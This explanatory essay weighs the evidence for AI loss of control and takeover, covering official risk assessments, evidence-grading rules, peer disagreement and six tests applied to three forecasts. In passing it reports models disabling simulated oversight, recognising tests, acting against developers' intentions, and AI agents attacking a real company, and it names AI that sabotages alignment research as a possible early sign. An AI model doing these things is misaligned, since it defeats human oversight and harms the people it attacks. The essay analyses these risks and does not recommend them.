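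An argument is open to abuse if it needs future generations to make a tiny probability matter. A danger with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people alive causes 0.008 deaths in expectation, so nobody needs to worry about it. Bostrom has suggested that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Counting those raises the expected loss to 10,000 lives, and the same reasoning would apply to any other story with those odds. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 10% chance doesn't need to count future lives to justify worrying about it, and Yudkowsky has long said that he worries about AI because he thinks disaster is likely.

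Another protection against muggers doesn't depend on how many people one counts. For every story in which paying the mugger brings a reward, one can invent another in which paying him brings a punishment. Without evidence for either, the stories cancel out. Similarly, one can counter the case for pausing AI by imagining that a pause would hand the technology to someone more reckless. Proponents of a policy to prevent a takeover therefore need evidence that a takeover is more than imaginable and that the policy would make it less likely.

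Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take a similar position. They accept the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific consensus is no excuse for ignoring irreversible harm, but note that a society that guards against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. They think weak evidence justifies looking for better evidence, for example through independent testing and incident reports.

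### How official assessments grade the evidence

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on modern AI, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. This includes gradual losses of control as well as rapid takeovers. For this to happen, they write, AI systems must have the necessary abilities, be inclined to use them harmfully, and work in an environment that gives them the opportunity.

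| Condition | What the report treated as established | What it treated as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | In laboratories, models have disabled simulated oversight, and they often recognise tests. They fail at long tasks and can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. | Which combination of abilities would be enough, and when systems might have it |
| Inclination | Existing systems sometimes act against the intentions of developers and users. | Whether such cases foreshadow worse ones, and whether current research on alignment will be enough |
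| Environment | The danger depends on what systems have access to and what they may do there. | How far competition will lead companies to neglect safeguards |

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They found too little evidence to say whether present abilities and inclinations would grow into such a risk, and gave no probability of their own. Their standard is demanding because it requires a system to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world. They treat a single ability shown in a laboratory as an early sign of risk.

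These findings go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but could not operate on their own for long periods. A month later, METR tested a model too capable for METR's tasks to measure properly, and in July agents spent days attacking a real company.

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the three conditions had now come together in a real system. The panel uses a weaker definition of loss of control, so its conclusion is not a complete reversal of the February finding. It counts any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they can easily regain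 control. OpenAI stopped its agents after it noticed them, so the attack on Hugging Face was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues defined it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that people will stay in control.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes recent experiments as evidence about component abilities, and current systems as incapable of causing a full loss of control. It cites the International AI Safety Report for the second claim, and Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the three documents are not three independent opinions.

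Uuk and colleagues published explicit rules for grading evidence. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that a system might need to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold in real use. They rated each point as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

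A study with any insufficient mark is rated "speculative". If most of its marks are cautionary, the property it examined is rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study found. If most are reasonable, the rating is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Self-copying was speculative because the only two studies disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", and they stress that this describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

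Uuk and colleagues' grade for situational awareness is surprising, because Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were starting to show it reliably. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues worry that a model may be reciting memorised facts about itself, while Bengio and colleagues were impressed that models recognise tests. The grade also depends on how strict the raters are. It becomes "highly implausible" with harsher marking and could become "weakly plausible" with more generous marking.

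Evidence for the most dangerous abilities may never reach the top grade, "highly plausible", before a disaster, because no responsible researcher would release a model on the internet to see whether it can spread. A regulator who waited for that grade might therefore act only after the disaster. Uuk and colleagues recognise this and advise regulators not to apply one threshold to different kinds of risk. Their studies also cover only models available up to mid-2025, so the grades don't account for the events of July 2026.

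### Disagreement between peers

Two people who apply all these standards carefully may still reach different conclusions. Philosophers call them epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have often done with equal success. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argued that both should become much less confident in their own answer and consider the two answers about equally likely.

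Adam Elga defended a general version of this idea in the same year. Before thinking about a question, a person should estimate how likely she is to be the one who is right if she and her adviser disagree. When they do disagree, she should keep to that probability, which is one half if the adviser is her peer. If she always favoured her own answer instead, then after a hundred disagreements she would conclude, without checking any of the answers, that she had been right in most of them and was therefore the better judge.

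Thomas Kelly replied that the original evidence still counts. If the correct share is $43 and one friend has added up the bill properly, the numbers on the bill support her answer. On the equal-weight view, those numbers no longer make any difference once both friends have given their answers. Kelly thinks the person who judged the evidence correctly may be entitled to stay closer to her first opinion, but this is hard to apply because both friends believe they judged it correctly.

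The adversarial collaboration of 2023 shows how much this could matter. The concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Someone who gives them equal weight could average the probabilities and get about 10%. She could also take the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\sqrt{\frac14\times\frac1{832}}\approx\frac1{58}$$

That is a probability of only 1.7%. The principle of equal weight leaves open which kind of average to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of six. On either calculation, at least one of the groups should have changed its estimate a lot, but both barely changed theirs. So they either ignored Elga's advice or didn't regard each other as peers.

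Elga argues that two people who disagree about abortion need not treat each other as peers if they also disagree about many connected moral questions, because each will think the other has a poor record on the subject. Proponents and sceptics of the takeover forecast are in a similar position, because they also disagree about how fast AI will improve and what aims it will have. But Christensen insists that a person's reasons for distrusting an opponent must be independent of the argument in dispute. The superforecasters' poor record of predicting AI test results meets this condition, though it is a better reason to distrust their forecasts of how fast AI will improve than their forecasts of takeover.

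Calling an opponent irrational implies that she judges evidence badly and so is not a peer, a claim that also needs independent support. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of a proponent's podcast, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That would be a legitimate ground, because a listener can check the reasoning without first deciding whether AI will take over. But the accusation seems overstated, since Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on these particular estimates and say they have no objection in principle to giving unique events a probability.

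Narayanan and Kapoor are just as dismissive in return, writing that nobody should show "any deference to the self-styled AI safety community's views on AI safety". Their main reasons are that the community is insular and relies on forecasting more than on peer review. Those reasons don't depend on which side of the dispute is right, so they can justify giving the community's opinions less weight, but not ignoring its arguments, which readers can examine for themselves.

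### Six tests

These standards can be combined into six tests of whether a scenario is well grounded. The first four have identifiable sources, and the last two draw together points made by several people.

1. *Does it state an outcome and a date?* Narayanan and Kapoor warn against ambiguous outcomes. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus once gave a 96% chance of "intelligence parity" between humans and machines before 2040, but the question defined parity as success in graduate exams.
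2. *Does it give a mechanism for every step?* Eric Xing asked for this in the article carried by Scripps News, when he said that laws need a "chain of physical evidence" behind them.
3. *Have people measured the abilities that it requires?* The grading rules of Uuk and colleagues provide a way to answer this.
4. *Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes to the assumptions?* titotal applied this test to the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applies a version of it to probabilities, and argues that an average can mislead when the estimates for single steps differ by several orders of magnitude.
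5. *Does it include what people would do to prevent the outcome?* This follows from the third condition of Bengio and colleagues, since people decide what AI systems have access to.
6. *Does it predict early signs that rival forecasts do not?* This combines the demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with Bayes' rule, under which an observation that every theory predicts cannot favour any of them.

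The tests measure how well supported a scenario is, not how probable it is. The table applies them to two forecasts by proponents and one by sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. The table's judgements are also a synthesis, and no published assessment has graded the three together.

| Test | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|
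| Outcome and date | Clear outcome but no date, since it depends on when someone builds superintelligence | Clear outcome and dates, often to the month | Slow change over decades, with no date by which it would have failed |
| Mechanism | Explains misalignment partly by analogy with evolution, and leaves the method of takeover open | Describes nearly every step, but assumes that AI learns to judge work that computers can't check | Explains slow adoption well, but says less about harm from unreleased models |
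| Measured abilities | Some evidence of unintended behaviour, but none of plans kept secret for months | Good evidence for progress in programming, but little for the takeover | Good evidence of limited use at work, but weaker for the AI companies themselves |
| Changed assumptions | Doesn't depend on one path, but fails if alignment turns out to be manageable | Dates shift by years with small changes, and the story needs unreadable reasoning and a close race | Holds for many rates of research progress, but weakens if AI can do great harm before wide adoption |
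| Human response | Governments can prevent the disaster beforehand, but nobody can stop it afterwards | Includes monitoring, a leak and a vote, and an ending in which people stay in control | Central to the forecast, which expects people to use their chances to intervene |
| Distinctive early signs | Few, because most of the misconduct it cites also fits other theories | Some, such as AI that sabotages research into its own alignment | Some, such as little change in most workplaces despite much better models |

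*AI 2027* does best on the first two tests, which is why critics have found more errors in it than in the other scenarios. Progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds to three-quarters of the predicted speed, and titotal could show exactly which equations produced the early dates. It does worst when someone changes the assumptions. Its account of how AI could speed up research therefore deserves some weight, but the specific months it gives for events deserve very little.

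*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids that weakness by not committing to a date or a fixed path. It can't be wrong about either, but readers have fewer chances to discover a mistake. That would be acceptable if the book argued only that superintelligence might kill everyone, but its title claims near-certainty, and its argument for misalignment is not strong enough to support that. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which shaped people without giving them the aims you would have predicted. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that evolution could adjust only genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in the network. On this view, a child's upbringing is a closer comparison, and parents can often predict the values their children will have. Until somebody shows which comparison is better, the analogy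 with evolution supports a serious possibility but not near-certainty.

The sceptical forecast has the best measurements, because people can count the hours workers spend using AI. But like the book, it sets no deadline. If AI is still changing most workplaces slowly in 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor can say they were right, and if change has sped up, they could say it is still slower than the enthusiasts predicted. Their confidence that people will have time to intervene also has to allow for harm from unreleased models, as in the attack on Hugging Face. They could make their forecast easier to test by stating what share of working hours would have to involve AI by 2030 for them to admit that adoption was not slow.
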